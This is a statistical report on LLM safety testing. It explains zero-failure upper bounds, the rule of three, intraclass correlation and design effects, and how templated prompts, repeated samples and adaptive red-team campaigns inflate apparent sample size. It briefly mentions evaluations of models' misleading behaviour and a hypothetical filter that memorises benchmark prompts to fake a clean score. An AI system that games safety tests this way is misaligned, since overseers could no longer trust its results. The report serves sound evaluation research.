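# Correlated Prompts, Repeated Samples and the True Sample Size of AI Safety Tests

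## What a zero-failure count says, and the assumption behind it

Companies that build large language models, which are programs that answer written prompts with text, test them for harmful answers before release. The testers write or gather prompts that ask for things the model ought to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and collect one or more responses to each. A response counts as a failure if a scoring rule marks it as harmful. The rule may be a human rater or a second model working from a written standard. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The testers therefore want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that a response fails, averaged over a stated population of prompts and over the model's randomness.

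Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, its published document on the model's behaviour, has a typical example. Anthropic scored single responses to single user queries and reported that Claude Opus 4.1 answered 98.76% of rule-breaking requests harmlessly. It still reported harmless response rates on single-turn requests for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that laboratories present such results as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy, and that regulators have begun to rely on them.

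A zero-failure count does not mean that the model cannot fail, since a finite sample can easily miss a rare failure. Readers need a figure for how high the failure rate could be when testers have seen no failures.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

The standard formula for a margin of error does not work when a test records no failures. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, so when p̂ = 0 it is zero however small the test was. Ten clean responses would then imply a failure rate of exactly zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians with the same problem, recommends using the exact binomial distribution instead, which takes only a few lines of algebra for a zero count.

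Let p be the failure rate. One response is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. So look for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. The 95% is how often, over many tests, the method gives a bound at or above the true failure rate. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability would require an assumption, made before the test, about the model's likely failure rate.

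Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to physicians in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) later urged surgeons to use it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They computed upper limits for published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to loss of a limb or death. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with up to 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations, or up to 12 per 100. They recommend the rule for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

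For language models, Kaur works out two cases. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and zero failures in 520 gives a bound of 0.57%, or about one response in 174. Zero failures in 2,100, the size of a Chinese-language subset of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, gives 0.14%, or about one in 701. Whether these bounds are low enough depends on the harm. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure in only 0.5% of attempts, so a clean run is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a clean run in 59.4% of attempts, so the result does little to distinguish it from a safer model.

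Published upper bounds for the same count can differ because some come from one-sided intervals and others from two-sided ones. For zero events in 1,000, the one-sided bound is 0.30%, but Bland reports 0.37% in *Detecting a single event*. He uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% instead of 5% on the right-hand side of the equation. The bounds below are one-sided unless marked otherwise, because a safety claim only has to rule out rates that are too high.

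*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a more basic objection to the whole procedure. It argues for a Bayesian approach, which starts from what is already known about the event, updates on the data, and works with the full range of uncertainty that results. It warns that an upper 95% bound chosen for caution may backfire when used in a later calculation or decision. That may well be right, but the Bayesian approach does not avoid the problem discussed here, because a Bayesian who treats n clean responses as independent updates on the same expression, (1 − p)^n.

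### Where independence enters

The expression (1 − p)^n has one factor for each trial, where a trial is one run of the chance process whose result goes into the count. In general, the probability that all n trials are clean is the probability that the first is clean, times the probability that the second is clean *given that the first was*, and so on. A tester can replace each of these probabilities with 1 − p only if the trials are independent, meaning that once the overall failure rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of another.

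If some of the responses resemble each other, a clean response makes the next one like it more likely to be clean. Some of the later factors then rise above 1 − p, and the product of all the factors is larger than (1 − p)^n. A clean test is therefore more likely at any given failure rate, and it doesn't rule out some rates that the formula excludes. Kaur, whose results all assume approximately independent trials, notes that any positive correlation within groups of prompts has this effect.

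An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tester writes 20 templates, each a fixed frame for a harmful request, such as a line in a film script or a question from a worried parent. The tester words each template in 10 ways, which makes 200 distinct prompts, and draws 5 responses from the model for each prompt. The scoring rule marks none of the 1,000 responses as harmful.

If the true failure rate is 0.3% and the 1,000 responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, which puts 0.3% at the upper bound. Now suppose the template fully determines whether a response is harmful, so that 0.3% of the templates the tester might have written always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. The failure rate across all responses is still 0.3%, but the test has only 20 chances to include a bad template, so the chance of seeing no failures is 0.997^20,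 or about 94%.

### Clusters, and how alike their members are

A cluster is a group of observations with a common source, such as the patients of one clinic or the pupils of one school. Clusters arise in safety tests in two main ways.

One way to group test prompts is by family, meaning all the prompts that share a template, a base request or some other origin. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, groups its test data this way. Its prompts come from a smaller set of "seed" requests, which the researchers translated into several languages and placed in templates. They treat rows with the same seed as dependent because the rows share its content, so they keep each family together when they compute margins of error. The margins are wide for the English-only results, which use at most 200 seeds.

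The other way is to draw repeated samples, which are several responses from the model to exactly the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is), and found failures even with the prompt and settings held fixed. Repeated samples are therefore not just copies of each other, and drawing more of them helps a tester estimate the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that a response to that particular prompt fails. The tester learns much less about prompts they never wrote.

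In the running example the two kinds of cluster sit one inside the other: five responses to a wording, ten wordings to a template.

Membership of a cluster may matter a great deal or not at all, and the usual measure of how much is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. Crocker, Natkin and colleagues (2022), in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, describe it as a measure of how strongly members of the same cluster resemble each other. Formally it is a ratio of variances:

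ρ = (variance between clusters) / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

ρ is 0 if the clusters all have the same average and their members vary around it, because the numerator is then zero, and ρ is 1 if the members of each cluster are identical and only the clusters differ. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with ten measurements on each of two rats. The variance is 83.3 between the rats and 16.6 within them, so ρ is 0.83.

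For an outcome that is either failure or no failure, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate, and the between-cluster part is the variance of the clusters' failure probabilities. If the overall failure rate is 5%, the total variance is 0.0475. If every template fails 5% of the time, ρ is 0. If one template in twenty always fails and the others never do, ρ is 1. If half of the templates fail 10% of the time and the other half never fail, the between-template variance is 0.0025 and ρ is about 0.05. Even a ρ this small can substantially reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large, an effect that survey statisticians measure with the design effect.

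### The same error in other sciences

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication and have argued about it for forty years. Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, using the example of a researcher who wants to know how fast maple leaves rot on a lake bed at a depth of one metre. She fills eight net bags with leaves, puts them all at a single spot, and weighs what is left a month later. Her eight measurements may describe that spot very well, but they contain no information on how the rate varies from place to place at that depth. If she does the same at ten metres and finds a significant difference, she has shown only that the two spots differ. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

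Hurlbert's definition concerns tests that compare treatments. Bounding a failure rate involves no such comparison, but the underlying problem is the same. In studies like the leaf-bag one, Hurlbert attributes it to taking measurements over a smaller space than the conclusion covers. Fifty responses to one template have the same limitation as fifty leaf bags placed at one spot.

Lazic uses height as an example. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten independent pieces of information about the population, but measuring one person ten times gives only one. In a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, he found the error in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%, which did not report enough detail to tell. Better awareness did not eliminate the problem. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments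 in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring, a design for which regulators publish clear guidance. Only 22% replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Whatever its merits for field ecology, this argument probably does not justify using the zero-failure bound on correlated responses. The derivation above multiplies n identical factors, and if the responses are correlated, the factors are not identical.

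Researchers who study language models have started to make the same complaint about their own field. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on these models, lists non-independence among the threats to valid conclusions. Its example is a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals artificially narrow. The running example in this report has the same problem, with trials in place of participants.

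### Three sample sizes for one test

In the test with 20 templates, 200 wordings and 1,000 clean responses, n could be any of those three numbers, and the exact formula gives a very different bound for each.

| What counts as one trial | n | 95% upper bound (one-sided) | Rule of three | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, as in Bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
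| Each distinct prompt | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Each template | 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 17% |

The first row is right if neither the template nor the wording affects the chance of failure. The second is right if the five responses to each wording always agree, but responses to two wordings of the same template are no more likely to agree than responses to wordings of different templates. The third is right in the extreme case above, where the 50 responses to a template either all pass or all fail.

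From the top row to the bottom, the bound grows by a factor of about 46, from roughly one response in 334 to one in 7. With the same 1,000 responses, a developer who had promised a failure rate below 1% could claim success on the first row but not on the other two. The rest of the text covers how to choose between the three rows, which depends on how alike the responses are and which failure rate the developer meant to promise.

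## Which failure rate is being bounded, and what counts as one trial

The developer in the running example could publish any of three claims based on its 1,000 clean responses. The first is about the tested-set rate, which is how often the model would fail if someone ran the same 200 prompts again. The second is about the population rate, which is how often the model would fail on a fresh selection from the much larger stock of prompts that the tester might have written but didn't. The third is a yes-or-no claim that no prompt makes the model fail, which is much stronger than a claim about either rate.

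Clustering can make the ordinary bound badly wrong if the developer's claim is about the population rate, but it does no harm if the claim is about the tested-set rate.

### The super-population

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. Researchers can then use the test to study an underlying skill, not just performance on the questions they happened to use. In a safety test, the skill is refusing harmful requests, and the population rate is the average failure rate over the super-population.

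Miller splits the score on each question into the average score the model would get over many attempts and the random variation of a single attempt. Chance enters both when the tester draws the questions and when the model answers them. A tester who cares only about the tested set can ignore the chance in drawing questions, because those questions are fixed. For conclusions about the population of questions, both kinds of chance matter, and extra answers to the same questions average out only the variation in the answers. Miller therefore warns against computing a standard error from all the repeated answers pooled together, and recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups.

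### Why every response counts for the tested set

Write N for the number of prompts, m for the number of responses to each, and π_i for the per-prompt failure probability of prompt i. If the model answers afresh each time, the chance of a completely clean test is

(1 − π_1)^m × (1 − π_2)^m × … × (1 − π_N)^m.

The tester wants to bound the average of the π_i, written π̄. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of N non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power N. The average of the numbers 1 − π_i is 1 − π̄, so

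(1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_N) ≤ (1 − π̄)^N.

Raising both sides to the power m turns the left side into the chance of a clean test and the right side into (1 − π̄)^(mN), which is the chance of no failures in mN independent trials with failure rate π̄. If π̄ is above the ordinary upper bound, the right side is below 5%, so the true chance of a clean test is also below 5%. Therefore 0.30% is a valid 95% upper bound on the average failure rate over the 200 tested prompts. The proof holds even if the prompts share templates or are near-copies of each other, because only the model's answers are random.

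For the same average failure rate, this test is more likely to catch a failure if some prompts fail more often than others. Suppose the average over the 200 prompts is 0.3%. If every prompt fails 0.3% of the time, the chance of 1,000 clean responses is about 5%. If one prompt fails 60% of the time and the other 199 never fail, the average is the same, but the chance of a clean test is 0.4^5, or about 1%, because all five responses to that one prompt must be clean.

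The proof needs each response to be a new draw from the model. If the testing software stores the first answer and returns it four more times, the tester has one response to that prompt, not five. If some prompts get more responses than others, the bound applies to an average failure rate that gives those prompts more weight.

### Why the same count fails for the population

For the population rate p, the prompts are also random. If one randomly drawn prompt is sampled m times, the chance that all m responses are clean is the average of (1 − π)^m over all the prompts the tester might have drawn. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least (1 − p)^m, because the curve (1 − π)^m bends upward. This inequality is in the opposite direction from the earlier one, so the ordinary bound can be too low.

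Suppose that 0.6% of the prompts in the population fail half of the time and the rest never fail, which makes the population rate 0.3%. For simplicity, this example ignores the templates and treats the 200 wordings as independent draws. Each wording gives five clean responses with probability 0.994 + 0.006 × 0.5^5, or about 0.9942, so the probability that all 200 do so is 31%. The ordinary calculation gives 5%.

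Nearly all of that 31% comes from the roughly 30% of tests that happen to contain none of the bad prompts. In those tests, the model's failure rate on the tested prompts is zero, so a developer who claims a rate below 0.30% *on these prompts* is correct. The claim is false only if the developer omits that qualifier, because it then also covers prompts that weren't tested.

So what should the tester count as one trial? It should be whatever someone would draw afresh to check the claim, and that settles the choice between the three bounds calculated earlier:

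- For a claim about new answers to the same 200 prompts, the trial is the response, and the bound is 0.30%.
- For a claim about new wordings of the same 20 templates, the trial is the wording, and the bound is 1.5%.
- For a claim about new templates, the trial is the template, and the bound is 13.9%.

These bounds hold however strongly the responses resemble each other. The chance that all five responses to a wording are clean is at most the chance that a single response is clean, so each wording contributes a factor of at most one minus its template's failure rate. The bound then follows from the argument in the previous section. The same reasoning works for templates. The 1.5% bound assumes that the tester drew the wordings independently from each template's possible wordings, and the 13.9% bound assumes that the tester drew the templates independently from the possible templates. A tester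 with evidence that responses within a template are only weakly alike could justify a bound below 13.9%.

### The fixed-benchmark objection

Someone who runs a public benchmark might object that the clustering of its prompts needs no correction, because the prompts were never a sample. Everyone who uses AdvBench, for example, gets the same 520 prompts, and only the model's answers vary between tests.

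The proof above shows that this objection is right about the tested-set rate, and for some purposes that is the rate to report. For example, a developer may want to know whether an update has broken refusals that the previous version got right, or a company may sell a product that only sends the model prompts from a fixed menu.

Safety claims usually cover more than the tested prompts. Kaur describes a safety evaluation as an inference from performance on the test to behaviour under deployment conditions that the test did not include. The tested-set rate can mean very little by itself. For example, a developer could install a filter that recognises the 520 AdvBench prompts word for word and returns a refusal. The developer would then know, without running the test, that the tested-set rate was zero, but anyone who changed a single word in a prompt would get the same answer as before. Presumably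 nobody would accept this as a safety result, because nobody was asking about those 520 prompts in particular.

A better version of the objection is that the tester wrote the 20 templates that came to mind, rather than drawing them at random from a super-population. This is a fair complaint, and it means that any bound on the population rate assumes the templates are at least roughly like a random draw. But rejecting that assumption doesn't restore the 0.30% bound. It leaves a developer with a bound on the tested prompts and no statistical bound on the others, which is worse than a bound of 13.9%.

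The tester can also make the super-population less hypothetical by writing down the instructions used to produce the templates. The population is then all the templates that other writers would produce from the same instructions. This is much narrower than "all harmful requests", but another team could check it by following the instructions.

Some researchers already count each prompt as one trial. For its experiments on refusals, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) collected 8 completions for each of 461 prompts from each of two models, or 7,376 in all. It computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap over prompts, recomputing the result on 1,000 random redraws from the list of prompts. The intervals therefore reflect the number of prompts, not the number of completions. They would still be too narrow if many prompts came from shared templates, because this bootstrap treats each prompt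 as an independent draw.

Developers often report larger units, such as whole test sessions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. To generalise to new situations, a reader would also need to know how many distinct scenarios the sessions covered. A session might be a reasonable trial if each one used a different scenario, but if 100 scenarios were run 41 times each, the sample for that purpose could be as small as 100.

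### Claude 2: four prompts or four responses?

A 2023 disclosure shows how easily prompts and responses get mixed up as units. According to Kaur, the model card for Claude 2 describes a held-out set of 328 prompts and reports that Anthropic sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in total. The card also reports four cases in which a response was scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal.

If each prompt counts as one trial, the observed rate is 4 flagged prompts out of 328, or 1.2%. Kaur gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, which assumes the 328 prompts are independent draws.

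The meaning of the 1.2% also depends on how Anthropic counted failures. If it flagged a prompt whenever any of the five responses was harmful, the 1.2% is the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in five tries. That share would have been higher for the same model and prompts if Anthropic had drawn more responses. For example, a prompt that gets a harmful response 10% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one in five tries and a 65% chance in ten.

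The rate per response is a different quantity, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published figures, which omit the number of harmful responses. Readers can only estimate a range, which is 4 to 20 harmful responses from the four flagged prompts under the same assumption about flagging. The card notes that in one flagged case the model went wrong in about half of its sampled responses, presumably two or three of the five. That narrows the range to between 5 and 18, or 0.30% to 1.1% of the 1,640 responses. If Anthropic instead flagged prompts by their average score, even this range is unreliable, since some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced a harmful response.

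Dividing 4 by 1,640 doesn't estimate any failure rate, because the 4 counts prompts and the 1,640 counts responses. The result would be 0.24%, with an exact interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.62%. This would make the model look five times safer than the rate per prompt does, and make the estimate look more precise.

Kaur considers the rate per response closer to what a deployment claim is about, because users receive responses, not prompts. That seems right for ordinary users. But someone determined to get a harmful answer can ask the same thing again, and for that person the chance of at least one harmful response in five tries is probably more relevant. A developer with the raw results could publish both.

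Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the model's launch announcement, describes an internal test on "a large representative set of harmful prompts" and reports that Claude 2 was twice as good at giving harmless responses as Claude 1.3. Whether or not this was the same set of 328, calling it "representative" is a claim about a population, which the announcement does not identify. Such omissions were not unusual. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from leading developers, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information about dependence needed to interpret it.

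### Whether any failing prompt exists

None of the bounds so far supports the claim that no failing prompt exists. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion will pass almost any test of 1,000 prompts, and so will a model that never fails.

Kaur puts this in terms of likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. One hypothesis is that the model can produce the harmful output under some method of eliciting it, and the other is that it can't under any. If the tester finds a harmful output and reproduces it, using a procedure that gives a false alarm with probability ε, the result favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. A test that finds no harmful output gives a factor close to 1 however many prompts it used, because when failures are rare enough the tester would expect to see none under either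 hypothesis.

Whether any prompt can ever make a model fail may not be worth asking. Unless the software cuts off unlikely words, every possible text has some tiny probability of appearing, so a failing response is always possible in principle. It is more useful to set a threshold and ask, for example, whether any prompt makes the model fail at least half of the time. A random sample with no failures can't rule out such a prompt either, since one among billions would add almost nothing to the population failure rate. Anthropic likewise acknowledged when it announced Claude 2 that no model is immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

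### An adaptive campaign is one trial

People who want to find a failing prompt usually hire a red team, a group that attacks the model on purpose, rather than sampling prompts at random. An expert tries a request, looks at the refusal, changes the framing and tries again, perhaps sending a hundred prompts in an afternoon. Even if none of them works, this doesn't justify reporting 0 failures in 100 trials and an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, because that bound assumes independent random trials and the expert chose each prompt after seeing earlier refusals.

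Kaur argues that the expert has run one trial. Each prompt depends on the responses before it, so the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. The chance of success might be higher on the hundredth prompt than on the first, because the expert has learned something, or lower, because the expert has run out of ideas. The tester therefore has no single p to put into (1 − p)^100. A second trial would mean restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur says evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of analysis in their own favour by counting adaptive prompts as separate trials.

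The tester can bound the probability that a campaign of this kind succeeds. One failed campaign gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 95%, which is nearly useless. Five independent failed campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%.

This makes red-teaming look weaker than it is, because a single campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of passive prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of models with acceptable risk. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model's risk is acceptable. To get the same evidence from prompts that produce failures 0.1% of the time on the riskier model and 0.05% of the time on the safer one, a tester would need about 4,400 independent responses with no failures.

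How much evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the gap between its success rates against risky and acceptable models. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than the single failure in the previous example. To estimate the success rate against risky models, the tester must run the campaign on a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often the campaign succeeds against them.

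### Test prompts and deployment prompts

Even if the templates are a random sample from a well-defined population and 13.9% is a correct upper bound on the failure rate for that population, it does not bound the failure rate in deployment if users' prompts come from a different distribution.

Kaur argues for this with a hypothetical model that fails on every prompt of a certain kind and on no others. If that kind is almost absent from the test population but makes up nearly all of the deployment traffic, the test will very probably find no failures, and the deployed model will fail nearly every time. For instance, if a model fails whenever someone writes to it in Portuguese, a test population with almost no Portuguese prompts would give very little warning of the failures users would see after a launch in Brazil. A larger sample from the same test population would tighten the bound on the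 failure rate in that population, not on the rate in deployment.

Kaur also measured how much AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, differ from ordinary traffic, using 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. On a measure based on word frequencies, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on a neural network gave 0.19 and 0.055.

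Collections of harmful requests are unlikely to resemble everyday questions, and similarity scores can't show which group of prompts makes the model fail more often. Ordinary questions are probably safer than AdvBench prompts, so a bound from AdvBench would probably be too pessimistic for ordinary users. The worrying comparison is with the prompts that real attackers write. Kaur makes no claim about that distance and knows of no large public collection that could be used to measure it.

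The developer needs an assumption that links the two distributions. A simple one is that no prompt is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test population. The deployment failure rate is then at most K times the population rate. With K = 3, the bound of 13.9% becomes 42%. For ordinary users, a developer might be able to defend some value of K by comparing logs with the test set. Defending a value for attackers is much harder, because they look for prompts that the tester didn't think of.

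## How correlation shrinks the effective sample size

The 13.9% bound treats the running example as 20 trials. If responses to the same template are only weakly correlated, the 1,000 responses contain more information than 20 independent trials would, and the developer needs to know how much more. Survey statisticians have the same problem. Interviewing 50 people in each of 20 villages is cheaper than interviewing 1,000 people scattered across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other.

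They measure the loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision.

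### Deriving the design effect

Each response scores 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If the failure rate is p, each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The observed failure rate is the average of the scores, and its variance measures how much it would vary if the tester repeated the whole test with new templates.

Start with a single template and its m responses. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are m variances, each equal to σ². There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each has covariance ρσ², because the intraclass correlation ρ is also the correlation between two members of the same cluster. Therefore

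variance of the template's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing the total by m turns it into an average, which divides the variance by m²:

variance of the template's average = (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The test has G templates. If they are independent, averaging over them divides the variance by G, and since the number of responses is n = Gm,

variance of the observed failure rate = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

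For n independent responses the variance would be σ²/n, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Kish (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, gives a short version of this derivation in which ρ is the *average* correlation over all pairs in the cluster, so the formula still works if some pairs are more alike than others.

A small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size because the formula multiplies it by m − 1. In the running example, each response shares its template with 49 others, so m − 1 is 49.

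| ρ within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size of the 1,000 responses | Ceiling for 20 templates (G/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so at ρ = 0.1 the margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as the ordinary formula gives. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, comes close to ρ = 1 because it ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, where a model's answers hardly vary. Counting every run would raise n from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

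The correction can also change whether one model appears better than another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and its design effect is around 40. For a model scoring 75%, the correction widens the 95% margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. When *DiagnosticIQ* counted each rule as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

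### The ceiling on adding responses

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives

n_eff = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

As the tester adds responses to each template, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and n_eff rises towards G/ρ but never exceeds it, because extra responses don't reduce the error from having only 20 templates.

With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size in the running example is 169 and cannot exceed 200 without more templates. If the tester doubled the test to 2,000 responses by adding wordings to the same templates, it would rise only to 183. Doubling the number of templates instead, with 50 responses to each, would raise it to 339.

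Medical researchers meet this ceiling in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) consider a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each arm. If the researchers could assign women individually, they would need 385 per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. With whole teams assigned, the trial is feasible only if 385 multiplied by ρ is less than 20, the number of teams per arm. Similar trials had values of ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. At the low end the product is about 2, and 22 women per team are enough. At the high end it is about 27, so no number of women per team would be enough.

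A developer can run the same check before a safety test. Suppose the developer wants the precision of 300 independent responses, roughly the number the rule of three gives for a target failure rate below 1%. With 20 templates, that is possible only if ρ is below 20/300, or about 0.067. This limit doesn't apply if the developer can write more templates, just as *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* finds no limit on a trial's power when researchers can add clusters.

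Existing studies of language models show how quickly the returns from repeated sampling diminish. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name particular people in their answers, collected 2,400 responses at 20 per prompt and calculated an effective sample size of 407. With its ρ of 0.258, more responses to the same prompts could not have raised that figure above about 465. Ten responses per prompt would have halved the number of model calls and still given an effective sample size of about 361.

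With only one cluster, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. It extrapolated that even unlimited ratings from the least correlated model would be worth only 1.99. The same arithmetic applies to one of Miller's examples, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Here ρ is 1/3, so repeated answers to a question are worth at most three independent ones.

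### Templates, wordings and samples together

The calculation so far treats the 50 responses to a template as one cluster, although five samples of the same wording are probably more alike than responses to two different wordings. To separate similarity within a template from similarity within a wording, we can write each score as the overall failure rate plus a deviation for the template, one for the wording and one for the individual response, with variances σ²_template, σ²_wording and σ²_sample.

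With T templates, W wordings of each and K samples of each wording, the overall average contains T template deviations, TW wording deviations and TWK sample deviations. If the deviations are independent, its variance is

σ²_template/T + σ²_wording/(TW) + σ²_sample/(TWK).

Adding templates shrinks all three terms. Adding wordings shrinks the last two, and adding samples shrinks only the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that templates account for 0.4 of the total variance, wordings for 0.3 and samples for 0.3. In the running example, the variance of the mean is then 0.4/20 + 0.3/200 + 0.3/1,000 = 0.0218. A single response has variance 1 on this scale, so the effective sample size is 1/0.0218, or about 46. The template term makes up 92% of the variance of the mean, and the tester can only reduce it by writing more templates.

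| Templates | Wordings of each | Samples of each wording | Responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 46 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 43 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 49 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 200 | 77 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Cutting the five samples to one saves 800 responses and barely reduces precision. Using the same 200 responses on 40 templates with 5 wordings each gives a much more precise estimate than the original 1,000 did, though templates take more work to produce than responses. The table's figures also depend on the new templates being as different from the old ones as the old ones are from each other. If the twenty extra templates are light rewrites of the first twenty, they belong to the existing clusters and the gain mostly disappears.

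The single-level formula also gives 46 if ρ is the average correlation between responses to the same template. Two responses to the same wording also share a template, so their correlation is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Responses to different wordings of one template have a correlation of 0.4. Each response shares its wording with 4 others and only its template with another 45, so the average correlation is about 0.42 and the design effect is 21.8.

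A tester who accounted only for repeated samples would treat each wording as a cluster of five. With ρ = 0.7, this gives a design effect of 3.8 and an effective sample size of 263, which is almost six times too high. The cluster has to be the widest group whose members share something that affects the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, follows this rule by defining a cluster as a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them. In one of its measurements, 195 prompt identifiers reduce to 75 clusters.

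Medical statisticians have similar formulas for three-level trials. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes them as fairly easy to calculate, but notes that researchers may lack good estimates of the inputs. The developer will probably have the same problem, since the three variance shares are rarely known before a test.

### Clusters of unequal size

Testers often end up with many more responses to some templates than to others. If template g has m_g responses, the number of ordered pairs within templates is the sum of m_g(m_g − 1), and the earlier derivation gives a design effect of

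1 + (m* − 1)ρ, where m* = (sum of m_g²)/n.

Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derive a more general version that allows for weights. They assume that every observation has the same variance, that any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and that observations in different clusters are uncorrelated.

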